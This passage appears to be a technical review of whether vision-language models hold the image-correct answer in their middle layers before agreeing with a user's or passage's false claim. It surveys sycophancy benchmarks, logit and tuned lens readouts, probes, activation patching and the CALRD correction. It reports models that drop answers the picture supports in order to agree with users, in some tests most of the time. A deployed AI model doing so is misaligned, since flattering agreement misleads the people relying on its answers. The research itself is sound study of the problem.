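# Do vision-language models form the image-correct answer in middle layers before agreeing with a false claim?

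## How an answer is read from the middle of a vision-language model

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. If a user shows it a photograph of a red car, says the car is blue and then asks what colour the car is, the model will often answer "blue". Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user against the evidence. Here, the image-correct answer is "red", which the picture supports, and the claimed answer is "blue".

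The model computes its reply in a stack of a few dozen layers. After each layer, it holds a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for every piece of the input. Researchers can record these hidden states and, with some care, turn them back into words. This lets them investigate whether "red" was ahead of "blue" at some layer before the model said "blue", which the reply alone doesn't show.

There are three main possibilities. The middle layers may favour "red" until the last layers switch to "blue", which would be a late-layer override. The claim may prevent the model from ever favouring "red". Or the model may never settle on a colour from the image, in which case the claim supplies one. The difference has some practical importance because a repair to the last few layers could recover the correct answer only if earlier layers had already formed it.

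### How often models agree with a false claim

Rahman, Anwar and colleagues (2025), in *PENDULUM*, assembled 2,003 questions about 751 images and asked five models three versions of each question: neutral, with a correct hint and with a false hint. For a picture of a dog, the false hint is "I see a wolf there." With the false hint, GPT-5 went from right to wrong on 5% of all questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 8%, Llama 3.2 11B on 13%, Qwen-VL-Max on 17% and Janus-Pro-7B on 23%.

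These figures understate the effect on weak models, because a model can only lose an answer that it had. Janus-Pro got 48% of the neutral questions right and lost nearly half of those correct answers under false hints. Qwen-VL-Max lost about a quarter. GPT-5's accuracy under false hints is identical to its neutral accuracy in every image category, which is probably a copying error, so it is safer to describe its result as "low" than as 5%. The effect was starkest on puzzle pictures, where the hint almost determined Qwen-VL-Max's answers. It scored 43% with no hint, 100% with a correct one and 3% with a false one. Accuracy scores cannot show whether the model had a good reading of the picture and dropped it, or had only a shaky one to begin with.

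Milder pressure can also change a model's answer. In *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2025) added hesitant opinions to yes/no questions ("I think the answer is…, but I'm really not sure") and in other cases had the user reject the model's first answer. Of the questions a model had first answered correctly, wrong opinions turned 13.0% into errors for Qwen2-VL-7B and 19.3% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, both fairly old open models. Pi and colleagues then replaced the images with written descriptions that contained the answer. Under pressure, GPT-4o changed 7.5% of its answers with the descriptions and 12.4% with the images, though these figures include changes from wrong to right. Shrinking the images to a sixteenth of their resolution raised the share of answers that InternVL2-8B changed from 19.5% to 22.2%. They take this as a sign that models give way because they have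 low confidence in visual input. The rise is modest, but if the explanation is right, in some cases of agreement the model never had a firm answer of "red" to override.

Outsiders cannot inspect the hidden states of GPT-5 or Gemini, so the layer-by-layer evidence comes from models with public weights. In *PENDULUM*, such models agreed with false claims more often than GPT-5 and Gemini did.

### Four kinds of pressure

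Studies often merge several kinds of pressure towards a wrong answer. They should separate these pressures, because the wrong answer comes from a different source in each case.

The most familiar kind of false claim is a user's stated opinion, such as "I think the car is blue." Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, tested such opinions on seven text-only models with multiple-choice exam questions. When the user wrote only "I believe the right answer is B", always naming a wrong answer, the models agreed 63.7% of the time on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert made almost no difference, but "They believe" had less effect than "I believe". Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, compared wrong suggestions from the user with ones attributed to a Stanford professor,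 and found that the speaker mattered in some models and not in others. On questions that it otherwise answered correctly, and without written reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B followed the professor 84% of the time and the user 38% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B followed both about 51% of the time.

A false context passage is a caption, retrieved document or other text in the prompt that describes the car as blue. Nobody is expressing a view, so the model has nobody to please. A model that follows the passage may be treating it as a second source of evidence, which is often sensible in ordinary use.

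With a leading yes/no question, such as "Is the car blue?" or "The blue car is parked, isn't it?", the competing answers are "yes" and "no" rather than colours. A model that tends to say "yes" in general will look as if it agrees with the user. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) found that LLaVA-1.5-7B, a much-studied model, answered "Yes" to everything on three benchmarks when the question came before the image. The items that Pi and colleagues used are yes/no questions with an opinion attached, so they combine two kinds of pressure.

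Stored knowledge can mislead a model even when the prompt contains no claim. A model shown a picture of a blue banana and asked for its colour can answer "yellow" because bananas in its training data were nearly always yellow. The word "yellow" isn't in the prompt, so it has to come from the model's weights. When the prompt includes a user's false opinion or a false passage, the model can copy the wrong answer from the text. Copying might then explain why that answer rises in late layers, but it can't explain a late rise of "yellow". Results about bananas therefore don't automatically apply to users who misdescribe cars.

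### From the picture to the answer position

A vision-language model typically joins an image encoder, a separate vision network, to a language model. The encoder cuts the picture into patches of fixed size and turns each patch into a vector (Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, 2024, *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*). A small connecting module then converts these vectors to the format that the language model uses for words. In LLaVA, an early open model, this module is a single trained matrix (*Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). In Qwen3-VL, it is a two-layer network that merges each 2×2 block of visual features into one vector, according to the technical report by the model's developer, Qwen (2025). The resulting vectors, called image tokens, enter the language model in a single sequence with the text tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

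Qwen3-VL receives the image at the input and again in its first three language-model layers, where it adds features from three intermediate levels of the image encoder to the hidden states. This is a variant of a design called DeepStack. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) tested which entry point the answer depends on by recolouring one object from red to blue at one and leaving it red at the other. In Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B, recolouring the object only at the input changed 65% to 74% of the answers about it, while recolouring it only at the deeper layers changed none. In the original DeepStack model, recolouring at the deeper layers changed 63% of answers and recolouring at the input changed 5%. A readout from the first layer or two of such a model uses a hidden state that has not yet received all the image features. Readouts from middle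 layers avoid this problem in both designs, because the last features are added by the fourth layer.

Each token keeps its own hidden state as it passes up through the layers. For the token at position $i$, layer $\ell$ performs the update

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}$$

where $a_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and $f_i^{\ell}$ is the output of a feed-forward network that works on this token alone. The layer adds to the old vector and does not replace it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream, and they point out that whatever a layer writes there persists unless another layer actively deletes it. This affects how to picture an override. The last layers need not erase "red" from the sum. They may only add more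 in favour of "blue".

A causal mask on attention prevents each token from drawing on later tokens, so only the last token of the prompt can draw on the full image, question and claim. The model uses that token's final hidden state to compute the probabilities for the first word of the reply. This makes it the answer position, where researchers take most of their readings. In a chat model, it usually holds a formatting marker that opens the reply, not a word of the question. Experimenters tend to ask for a one-word or one-letter answer because the first word of a longer reply might be uninformative, such as "The".

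Zhang and colleagues traced when visual information reaches the answer position in four LLaVA models. They blocked attention between chosen groups of tokens at chosen layers, a technique called attention knockout, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. They used only questions that the models normally answer correctly, with no false claims. General information about the picture passed to the question tokens in the lower layers, and details of the relevant object followed in the middle layers. The combined information moved to the answer position only in the higher layers. The absence of "red" from the answer position at layer 5 is therefore weak evidence of anything, because the colour has not yet arrived there in these models. Zhang and colleagues also found that answers first appear in lower case and are capitalised later, so an experimenter who tracks only the token "Red"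 will conclude that the answer emerges later than it does.

The order of the prompt also matters, because the causal mask prevents tokens from depending on anything that comes after them. Training prompts usually run system prompt, image, question, as *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) describes, and according to Abhinandan and colleagues most model cards recommend putting the image first. In that order, image tokens cannot depend on the question or the claim. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) rely on this in *Read Together, Answer Apart*, where they put up to 16 questions after one image without changing the image tokens. In the red car example, the sentence "the car is blue" therefore cannot alter how the model encodes the car, and can only affect processing from its own place in the prompt onwards.

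That guarantee no longer holds when the question comes before the image. In Qwen3-VL, Abhinandan and colleagues compared the image tokens' hidden states when a question was included with those for the image alone. The average cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) was 0.91 when the question came last, and the system prompt accounted for the small difference from 1. When the question came first, the average was 0.86, and the similarity fell to 0.62 for the most affected patches. A study that states the false claim before the image is therefore testing a different computation from one that states it afterward.

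When the image comes first in the prompt, the colour seems to reach the answer mainly through the text. Abhinandan and colleagues cut the answer position's attention to the image at all 36 layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, and accuracy on 250 yes/no pairs did not change. Cutting its attention to the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points. Guo and colleagues found a related route in 14 models. When they stopped earlier questions in a prompt from attending to the image, answers to later questions got worse by 1.8 points overall. These effects are small, but they fit the path Zhang and colleagues found in older models. The false claim is in the same text, so "red" and "blue" may already compete before either appears at the answer position.

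### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A language model ends with a fixed output step. It normalises the last hidden state, which puts the vector on a standard scale. It multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_U$, which gives every word in the vocabulary a score, the logit. A softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The logit lens applies the same step to the hidden state after an earlier layer $\ell$:

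$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h^{\ell})\big)$$

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 for the text model GPT-2, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, recount. They also give a neat account of what it computes. Because layers only add to the residual stream, the final logits equal

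$$W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\Big(h^{\ell} + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}\big(a^{k}+f^{k}\big)\Big)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, and the logit lens sets the sum to zero. It gives the word that the model would favour at layer $\ell$ if the remaining layers contributed nothing.

In an invented example, "red" has a logit of 14 and "blue" a logit of 12 at layer 22 of a 36-layer model. A softmax over the two words gives "red" 88%. At layer 36, "red" has 15 and "blue" has 18, so "blue" gets 95%. An experimenter would record a late-layer override, even though the logit for "red" went up. To compare models of different sizes, researchers can divide the layer's number by the total number of layers, which gives layer 22 a relative depth of 0.61. Most researchers track the gap between the two competing answers and ignore the rest of the vocabulary.

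Longer answers need a different procedure. *From Vision to Language* (2026) inserts a whole caption, true or false, where the reply would go, and applies the output step at every layer to get a probability for each word in turn. The lens can also be applied to tokens outside the answer position. In late layers of Qwen3-VL, Abhinandan and colleagues decoded image tokens into words that fit the patch, such as "striped" on a cat. Decoding "red" at the car's patches would show that the colour is available there, but not that the model has formed an answer to the question.

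The format of the hidden states can drift from layer to layer, and in some models the logit lens produces little sense until late in the stack. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues inserts a small correction for each layer before the output step:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell h^{\ell} + b_\ell)\big)$$

Here $A_\ell$ is a square matrix and $b_\ell$ a vector, which together make up an affine map. The language model itself stays frozen. Training adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, so as to minimise

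$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_L \,\|\, p_\ell)\big]$$

the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the lens's probabilities are from the model's final ones, $p_L$.

The training target is the model's own final output, whether right or wrong, so nobody supplies the label "red". Belrose and colleagues see this as an advantage because training doesn't reward the lens for learning facts the model hasn't learned. It also calls for some care when studying overrides, because the lens is trained to predict the model's final output. Feng and colleagues trained a tuned lens for each of three text-only models on a general text corpus before applying it to prompts with wrong suggestions. Had they trained on prompts full of false claims, the lens might have learned to output "blue" wherever an early layer contained signs that the model would answer "blue".

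### Probes and activation patching

A probe is a separate classifier that researchers train to read a chosen fact from hidden states. For the car, they would record the state at, say, layer 15 for a few thousand pictures of red and blue cars, fit a simple classifier to some of the recordings with the true colours as labels, and test it on the rest. A probe that succeeds on new pictures shows that the hidden state contains the colour, but not that the model uses the colour to produce its answer. Belrose and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes picked up features that did not affect the model's performance. Unlike either lens, a probe is trained on labels for the true colour, so it can find "red" in a state from which the model's own output step would not produce "red".

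Activation patching tests whether a hidden state has a causal effect on the model's output. The researcher runs the model with and without the false claim and saves the hidden states from the run without it. They then run the model with the claim again, but replace one hidden state, for example the one at the answer position after layer 20, with the saved state from the same position and layer, and let the remaining layers finish. If the reply changes from "blue" to "red", the difference between the two states was enough to change the answer. Because patching replaces the whole vector, it cannot by itself show which part of the vector's content caused the change.

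Patching the answer position at either end of the layer stack is uninformative. The output depends only on the last hidden state there, so a patch after the final layer always restores the reply of the run without the claim. A patch before the first layer does nothing as long as both prompts end in the same token. Researchers want to know how far up the stack a patch has to be before it takes effect, and whether that matches the depth at which a lens shows the two answers changing places. Wang and colleagues combined the two methods in text-only versions of Llama and Qwen. They used the logit lens to find the layer at which the user's wrong answer pulled ahead, then patched the models at that layer.

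## The view that late layers override an answer already formed

Researchers can test the override view by stopping a model before its late layers. If those layers replace a correct answer with a false one, stopping early should make the model more accurate whenever its prompt contains a false claim.

### False examples in text models

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, tested that prediction on eleven text-only models. They showed each model up to 40 worked examples of a classification task, such as labelling film reviews "positive" or "negative", followed by a new item to classify. In one version of the prompt every label was correct, and in another they rotated the labels so that every example of a class had the same wrong label. They read an answer from each layer with the logit lens and corrected the scores for any general preference a model had for one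 label over another.

Answers from the lower layers were about equally accurate with correct and with wrong examples. Accuracy then diverged at what Halawi and colleagues call a critical layer, continuing to rise with correct examples but falling with wrong ones. In GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. Switching off everything after layer 16 raised GPT-J's average accuracy with wrong examples from 37.4% to 47.7%.

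They also found that late copying of false labels causes a good part of GPT-J's error. Attention in each layer is divided among several heads that work independently. Switching off only the late attention heads raised accuracy to 47.6%, almost as much as switching off whole layers, while switching off only the late feed-forward networks raised it to 38.0%. The researchers then used a toy dataset to pick out five heads that attended to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new item. Removing those five heads shrank the accuracy gap between correct and wrong examples by 38.9% on average across 14 other datasets, while removing five random heads barely helped.

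GPT-J scored 65.5% with correct examples, so cutting off the late layers recovered only a little over a third of the accuracy it had lost to the wrong examples. Doing the same to GPT-NeoX, a larger model, raised accuracy only from 45.2% to 46.1%, which is within the margin of error. Halawi and colleagues also found that stopping at the critical layer often improved accuracy when all the examples were correct, so late layers can make answers worse even when the prompt contains nothing false.

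Forty consistently mislabelled examples are also very different from one user with a wrong opinion. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) applied the logit lens to a text model that received a stated opinion. The claimed answer rose sharply after layer 16, which is also where the correct answer rose when the prompt contained no opinion. That looks more like the claimed answer rising in place of the correct one than like a late reversal.

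### Real objects that drop out of captions

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MLLM can see?*, applied the idea to vision-language models. They studied captions that mention objects the picture does not contain, so no user or passage had made a false claim. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 photographs and cut each caption just before an invented object. They then fed the fragment (such as "Additionally, there is a") back to the model with the picture and read the probabilities for the next word at each of its 32 layers. Words for objects in the picture were more probable than the invented word mainly at layers 20 to 28, but no longer at the output.

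When the researchers removed the picture, 91.05% of the invented words were still among the model's likely continuations. They infer that the language model's own expectations displace the real object, so the conflict is with stored knowledge rather than with a user. It would help to know how often words for real objects also remain likely without the picture, because "car" is a likely continuation of "there is a" in any street scene.

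The selection of cases also favours the result. Wang, Chen and colleagues kept only fragments for which at least one real object was still among the likely words at the output, so the finding does not show how common the pattern is among all invented objects. Each fragment had one wrong word but could be completed by several real objects. Some early leads are to be expected when any of those objects could count as leading at any layer. The researchers also found that the most probable candidate in layers 20 to 28 was a real object in 61.69% of cases.

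Their correction method, DeCo, adds the scores from one of those layers to the final scores. With ordinary decoding, it cut the share of LLaVA-1.5 captions containing an invented object from 45.0% to 37.8%. So the middle layers held some usable information that the output had lost, though DeCo left most of the faulty captions uncorrected.

### A user who disagrees

*Have the Vision-Language Models Lost Confidence?* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tests a case closer to the red car example. Its benchmark, MM-SY, uses 1,500 simple questions about pictures. The model picks one of four options. If it picks correctly, the user objects in the next turn and asks for a particular wrong option. LLaVA-1.5 switched to that option 94.6% of the time. GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model with image input, switched about 31% of the time when the user objected gently and 57% when the objection was blunt.

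This design is attractive for testing the override view because the model's correct first reply shows that it could reach the answer. But the second reply comes from a new pass through the layers, with the first reply in its prompt. If a lens found "red" in the middle layers during that pass, the word might have come from the first reply rather than the picture.

Li, Ji and colleagues trained a probe on each layer to predict whether the model would give in to the user. They scored it by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random case of giving in above a random case of holding firm, so guessing scores 0.5. In the original LLaVA-1.5, the score had reached about 0.65 by layer 11. In two versions that the researchers had fine-tuned to resist wrong users, it continued to climb, to about 0.75 at layer 31. This suggests that the fine-tuning changed the upper layers most. The results don't show whether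 the image-correct answer was present at any layer, because the researchers never trained a probe to detect it.

Their attention experiment bears on the view more directly. They raised the model's attention to the image tokens in layers 16 to 32 only, without retraining. LLaVA-1.5 then gave in 64.4% of the time, down from 94.6%, and its accuracy on the first question rose from 84.7% to 88.3%, so the upper layers evidently affect whether it gives in. The same change in layers 1 to 16 cut sycophancy further but reduced first-question accuracy to 26.8%, which means the model was no longer working properly.

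The altered LLaVA-1.5 became less responsive to users in general, whether they were right or wrong, which complicates this result. When the model had started with a wrong answer and the user supplied the correct one, the original version accepted the correction 98.6% of the time and the altered version 67.0%. Also, if extra attention to the picture above layer 16 helps, the upper layers may still be gathering evidence from it, whereas a strict version of the override view holds that this work is over by then. The effect was also much weaker in the other two models. BLIP-2 went from 38.3% to 34.3%, and InstructBLIP from 68.8% to 59.6% with a loss of eight points in first-question accuracy.

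### Following both answers through the layers

The most direct evidence for the override view comes from *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, June 2026), which tracked both the image-correct answer and the claimed answer while a passage of text contradicted the picture. They call their finding "late-layer textual override".

For this they needed questions with both answers labelled, so they built Conflict-VQA, a dataset of 5,969 items. Each item has a picture, a question and two passages of a few sentences, which GPT-4o wrote from annotations of the scene. One passage describes the picture accurately, and the other is nearly identical but makes one statement false. In one example, the question is about the hair colour of a man in a black shirt. The accurate passage says that his hair "appears to be gray", and the false one says "blonde". The questions cover colours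 and other attributes, the presence of objects, counts, positions and activities. Two researchers checked every candidate item and discarded about 8%.

The false claim here appears in a context passage, so the results may not apply when a user says "I think the car is blue".

The researchers wanted to exclude items that a model gets wrong simply because it cannot make out the picture, so for each model they kept only the items it answered correctly in all five trials with the accurate passage. They call these the model's competent items. LLaVA-1.5-7B had 1,212, LLaVA-1.6-7B had 2,506 and Qwen3-VL-8B had 5,252.

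At each layer they applied the model's output step at the answer position and took the log ratio of the two answers:

$$r_\ell = \log\frac{p_\ell(\text{image-correct answer})}{p_\ell(\text{claimed answer})}$$

A positive value means the image-correct answer is more probable than the false one. Suppose the model would give "red", the image-correct answer, a probability of 0.30 at a middle layer and "blue" 0.10. The log ratio is $\log(0.30/0.10) = +1.10$. If "red" has 0.05 and "blue" 0.60 at the last layer, the log ratio there is $\log(0.05/0.60) = -2.48$. The softmax total cancels in the ratio, so the log ratio is the logit for "red" minus the logit for "blue". The middle-layer value would also be +1.10 if the two probabilities were 0.0003 and 0.0001 and an unrelated word were far more probable than both.

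The researchers sorted the competent items into three groups: the model was correct with the accurate passage, correct despite the false passage, or wrong because it followed the false passage. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, the average log ratio stayed positive at every layer for both groups of correct answers. For the wrong answers, it stayed positive through the early and middle layers and turned negative in the late ones.

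They then located the point in each run where the model's prediction changed most, which took two steps. Predictions in the lowest layers jump about, so the first step was to skip those layers. For this they used entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over the vocabulary:

$$H_\ell = -\sum_w p_\ell(w)\log p_\ell(w), \qquad L_{\text{start}} = \arg\max_\ell\,\big(H_{\ell-1}-H_\ell\big)$$

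$L_{\text{start}}$ is the layer where entropy falls most sharply, as the model begins to concentrate on a few words. Across their models it lay at a relative depth of 0.25 to 0.40. From there upwards, they compared each layer's probabilities with the next layer's using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

$$\mathrm{JSD}_\ell = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\ell\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\ell+1}\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac12\,(p_\ell + p_{\ell+1})$$

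The layer with the largest divergence is the transition layer. Its median relative depth was 0.75.

Failures and correct answers both had a transition at similar depths, but the direction of the shift differed. The researchers measured this direction by subtracting the average log ratio before the transition from the average after it. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, 85% of failures shifted toward the text. Correct answers shifted toward the image or held steady in 89% of cases with a false passage and 91% of cases with an accurate one. Li, Cheng and colleagues conclude that late layers sometimes help and sometimes hurt, and that the direction of the shift distinguishes these cases.

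In one example, the picture shows a yellow banana beside some brown donuts, and the passage says that the banana is brown. By the middle layers of LLaVA-1.6 (19 to 21), the image-correct answer, "yellow", was the top word in the entire vocabulary, not just ahead of "brown". After layer 21, "brown" took over and "yellow" dropped to about tenth place.

They suggest the cause is that language models learn from far more text than images, which leaves strong language priors in the deep layers. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't test it.

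### How much of the pattern comes from the method

The 85% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. A failure is by definition an item on which the claimed answer wins, so its log ratio must be negative at the last layer. Even if every log ratio started at zero, the failures would drift toward "blue" and the successes toward "red", and curves sorted by their endpoints would separate late.

Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026), in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, studied a different weakness, the tendency of vision-language models to choose longer answer options. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 200 questions about birds in which the correct option was short and the three wrong ones were long. The model got 144 wrong and 56 right. In both groups, all the options started near 0.25, which is chance. Between layers 20 and 28, the correct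 option fell to 0.10 in the errors and rose to 0.73 in the successes. The researchers describe this as late suppression of visual evidence, but on these averages the correct option was not ahead of the others before it fell.

Li, Cheng and colleagues found that the failures had a positive log ratio in the middle layers on average, which sorting cannot produce. This is their real evidence for an override. The 85% doesn't capture this evidence, because it counts both an item that moves from −0.2 to −2.5 and one that moves from +1.1 to −2.5 as shifts toward text, although only the second had a correct answer to override.

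The 91% for accurate passages is also ambiguous. In those items the passage and the picture both support "red", so a shift toward the image is also a shift toward the text. Late layers that always moved toward the text would produce both the 91% and the 85%. Only the items that the model got right despite a false passage show late layers moving against the text.

An average curve can also show an override that most of the failures never had. For example, if 30% of failures had a log ratio of +4 at some layer and the other 70% had −1, the mean would be +0.5. The banana example shows that individual cases exist, but not how many there are.

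The competence filter is also weaker than it sounds, because the accurate passage states the answer outright, as the examples in the paper's appendix show. A model could pass all five trials by reading that the man's hair is gray, without making out his hair at all. A model that fails later may therefore never have identified the answer from the picture. A run with the picture and no passage would have been a better test. This flaw probably doesn't create the positive log ratio, though. Items on which the model had no visual answer should pull the middle-layer average toward zero, unless something other than the picture favoured the correct word.

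Middle layers may well favour the correct answer for reasons unrelated to the image. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found that early layers of text models mostly guess common words. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of top guesses after the first layer, but only about a third of final predictions. On a sentiment task, the same model on average favoured "positive" until the last layer, whatever the text was. Belrose and colleagues also found that the logit lens is biased toward some words until the very end of the network.

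In Conflict-VQA, the correct answers come from an existing set of questions, while the claimed answers were chosen to contradict them. If the correct answers tend to be more common words, the log ratio will start out positive regardless of the picture. This is a serious worry because the average log ratio was already positive in the early layers, while Zhang and colleagues' attention experiments on LLaVA models suggest that details of the picture reach the answer position only in the higher layers. An early lead for "red" at that position is therefore unlikely to come from the car. Halawi and colleagues corrected for label preferences of this kind, but the log ratio includes no such correction.

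The instructions to GPT-4o made "yes" the claimed answer to every question about whether an object is present. If a general tendency to say "yes" emerges in a model's late layers, the log ratio will count it as an override by the text.

Stored knowledge could also favour the correct word. Bananas are usually yellow, so "yellow" might have reached the top at layer 19 even without the image. Repeating the run with the picture blanked out, or with a picture of a green banana, would show whether the answer came from the image or from stored knowledge.

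### A correction that needs no labels

Computing the log ratio requires knowing which answer is correct. Li, Cheng and colleagues also devised a correction that does not, Conflict-Aware Layer Reference Decoding (CALRD), which provides a test of their account. If confident middle-layer answers are often correct and the late layers discard them, then restoring such answers without checking whether they are correct should raise accuracy.

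CALRD takes the top word at the transition layer, $w^*$, whatever that word is. It notes the word's probability there, $c$, and the fraction of that probability that survives to the last layer, $\rho$, which it caps at 1. From these it computes a correction weight and blends the two layers' logits, $z$:

$$\lambda = c\,(1-\rho), \qquad z' = (1-\lambda)\,z_{\text{final}} + \lambda\,z_{\text{transition}}$$

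In the red car example, suppose the middle layer is the transition layer and "red" is its top word. Then $c = 0.30$ and $\rho = 0.05/0.30 = 0.17$, so $\lambda = 0.30 \times 0.83 = 0.25$. This equals the drop in the probability of "red" between the two layers, from 0.30 to 0.05. If "red" had kept its probability, the weight $\lambda$ would be zero and the output would not change.

Because the log ratio is a difference of logits, it blends in the same proportions:

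$$0.75 \times (-2.48) + 0.25 \times 1.10 = -1.59$$

"Blue" still wins, by about 5 to 1 instead of 12 to 1. Reversing the gap would take a weight of about 0.69, and the weight here is only 0.25. To change the answer, CALRD needs higher confidence at the middle layer or a smaller gap at the final layer. Suppose that "red" leads by 0.80 to 0.10 at the transition layer and trails by 0.25 to 0.60 at the final layer. The weight is then 0.55, the blended log ratio is +0.75, and the model outputs "red". So when CALRD does rescue an answer, that answer will usually have had some confidence behind it at the middle layer. The override view predicts this pattern, which an average curve cannot show.

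On Conflict-VQA with false passages, the correction raised LLaVA-1.6's accuracy from 42.35% to 49.51%. These figures are for greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most probable next word. The table gives all five models' accuracy on the full dataset, in per cent.

| Model | Accurate passage | False passage | False passage with CALRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 50.7 | 39.6 | 44.1 |
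| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 38.7 | 36.2 | 41.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 54.9 | 42.4 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.2 | 65.6 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.3 | 75.6 | 77.4 |

On PhD-icc, a set of yes/no questions with misleading passages, LLaVA-1.5 improved from 27.72% to 36.35%, and Qwen3-VL from 60.32% to 63.68%.

These gains answer the objection about sorting, because CALRD treats every item alike, without information about its outcome, and a pattern that existed only in the sorting could not improve accuracy. They also partly answer the objection about averages, since the method finds a transition layer for each item separately. With one fixed layer at a relative depth of 0.75 instead, LLaVA-1.6 scored 45.9% and kept about half the gain. Individual runs therefore do contain recoverable answers, at varying depths. The gains also don't depend on the competence filter, because these tests used all the items.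 But they don't show that the recovered answers came from the picture. Word frequency or stored knowledge could also make the correct word the top candidate at the transition layer, although frequency bias alone would seldom give one word a high probability that late in the model.

The passage is also wrong on every item in both tests, so any change that made a model attend less to text would improve its scores. Atabuzzaman and colleagues show how misleading such one-sided tests can be. They tried a rule on Qwen2.5-VL-7B that replaced the final answer with the one from layers 5 to 12 when the two differed in a way that suggested length bias. Accuracy rose from 26.6% to 45.5% on questions where the correct option was shorter than the others, but fell from 93.4% to 24.7% where it was longer. They could avoid this trade-off only by giving the method the question type in advance.

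CALRD is more selective than that rule, and it did no harm on POPE, a standard test of whether models can tell if a given object is in the picture. Qwen3-VL's score rose from 88.5 to 91.6. But POPE questions come without a passage, so they cannot show whether CALRD makes models ignore accurate text. Li, Cheng and colleagues had an accurate passage for every item in Conflict-VQA but did not test CALRD with them. That test would take little extra work. Accuracy with those passages should hold up if CALRD restores what the model got from the picture, and fall if it only weakens the influence of text.

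The PhD-icc results need care because random guessing would score 50% on yes/no questions. LLaVA-1.5 started far below that, at 27.72%, so even random interference would have raised its score. The same applies to InstructBLIP, which rose from 41.08% to 49.62%. Random interference can't explain the gains of the two Qwen models, which were already above 50%. Nor does it explain why DeCo did so little on Conflict-VQA, where it raised LLaVA-1.6 by only one point and slightly lowered both Qwen models. DeCo also brings back middle-layer scores, but it depends less on whether the late layers are discarding anything, and on PhD-icc it achieved about two thirds of CALRD's gain for LLaVA-1.6. The open-ended questions of Conflict-VQA are therefore the better evidence that CALRD finds something specific.

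LLaVA-1.5 is the exception in the table. Its score fell only 2.5 points when the false passage replaced the accurate one, and CALRD then raised it by 5.7. With CALRD, it scored higher with a false passage than the original model did with a passage that stated the answer. CALRD must therefore be partly correcting a more general fault, unrelated to the false claim. The improvement on POPE supports this, as does Halawi and colleagues' finding that late layers can do harm even after correct examples.

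Qwen3-VL, the newest of the five models, lost 15.7 points when a false passage replaced an accurate one, and CALRD recovered 1.8 of them. For LLaVA-1.6, it recovered 7.2 of 12.5. Li, Cheng and colleagues attribute Qwen3-VL's small gains to strong models already resolving more conflicts correctly, which leaves less to recover, but Qwen3-VL had lost as much as any model in the table. Either its middle layers seldom hold a confident correct answer when the passage is false, or they hold it in a form that the model's output step cannot read at that depth, and CALRD cannot show which. Activation patching might show whether the later layers use the middle-layer scores, but CALRD does not, because it adds those scores at the output, outside the model's own computation.

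## The same pattern when the image conflicts with stored knowledge

Li, Cheng and colleagues suspect that late layers favour the text because language models have strong language priors in those layers. If so, late layers should also replace the image-correct answer with a wrong one learned in training, even when nobody has made a false claim. Researchers test this with edited pictures, such as a blue banana or a three-legged ostrich.

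In Conflict-VQA, an early lead for the correct answer might come from stored knowledge rather than the image. A picture of a blue banana removes that doubt, because stored knowledge favours "yellow" and so cannot explain an early lead for "blue". Researchers usually also have the unedited picture, so they can swap the two, keep the question the same and see how much a readout depends on the image.

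These results apply only partly to false claims. They can show that a model is able to form an answer from the picture and lose it in later layers, but not that a false claim causes this loss, because the prompt here contains no wrong word to copy and no user opinion to agree with.

### Individual failures in counting

The average curves for Conflict-VQA did not show how many individual errors contain an override. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) counted such cases in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*. They used VLMBias, a set of pictures edited to change the number of a familiar feature, such as an animal's legs. Models do very badly on it. On 197 matched pairs, Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the normal pictures and 6 of the edited ones.

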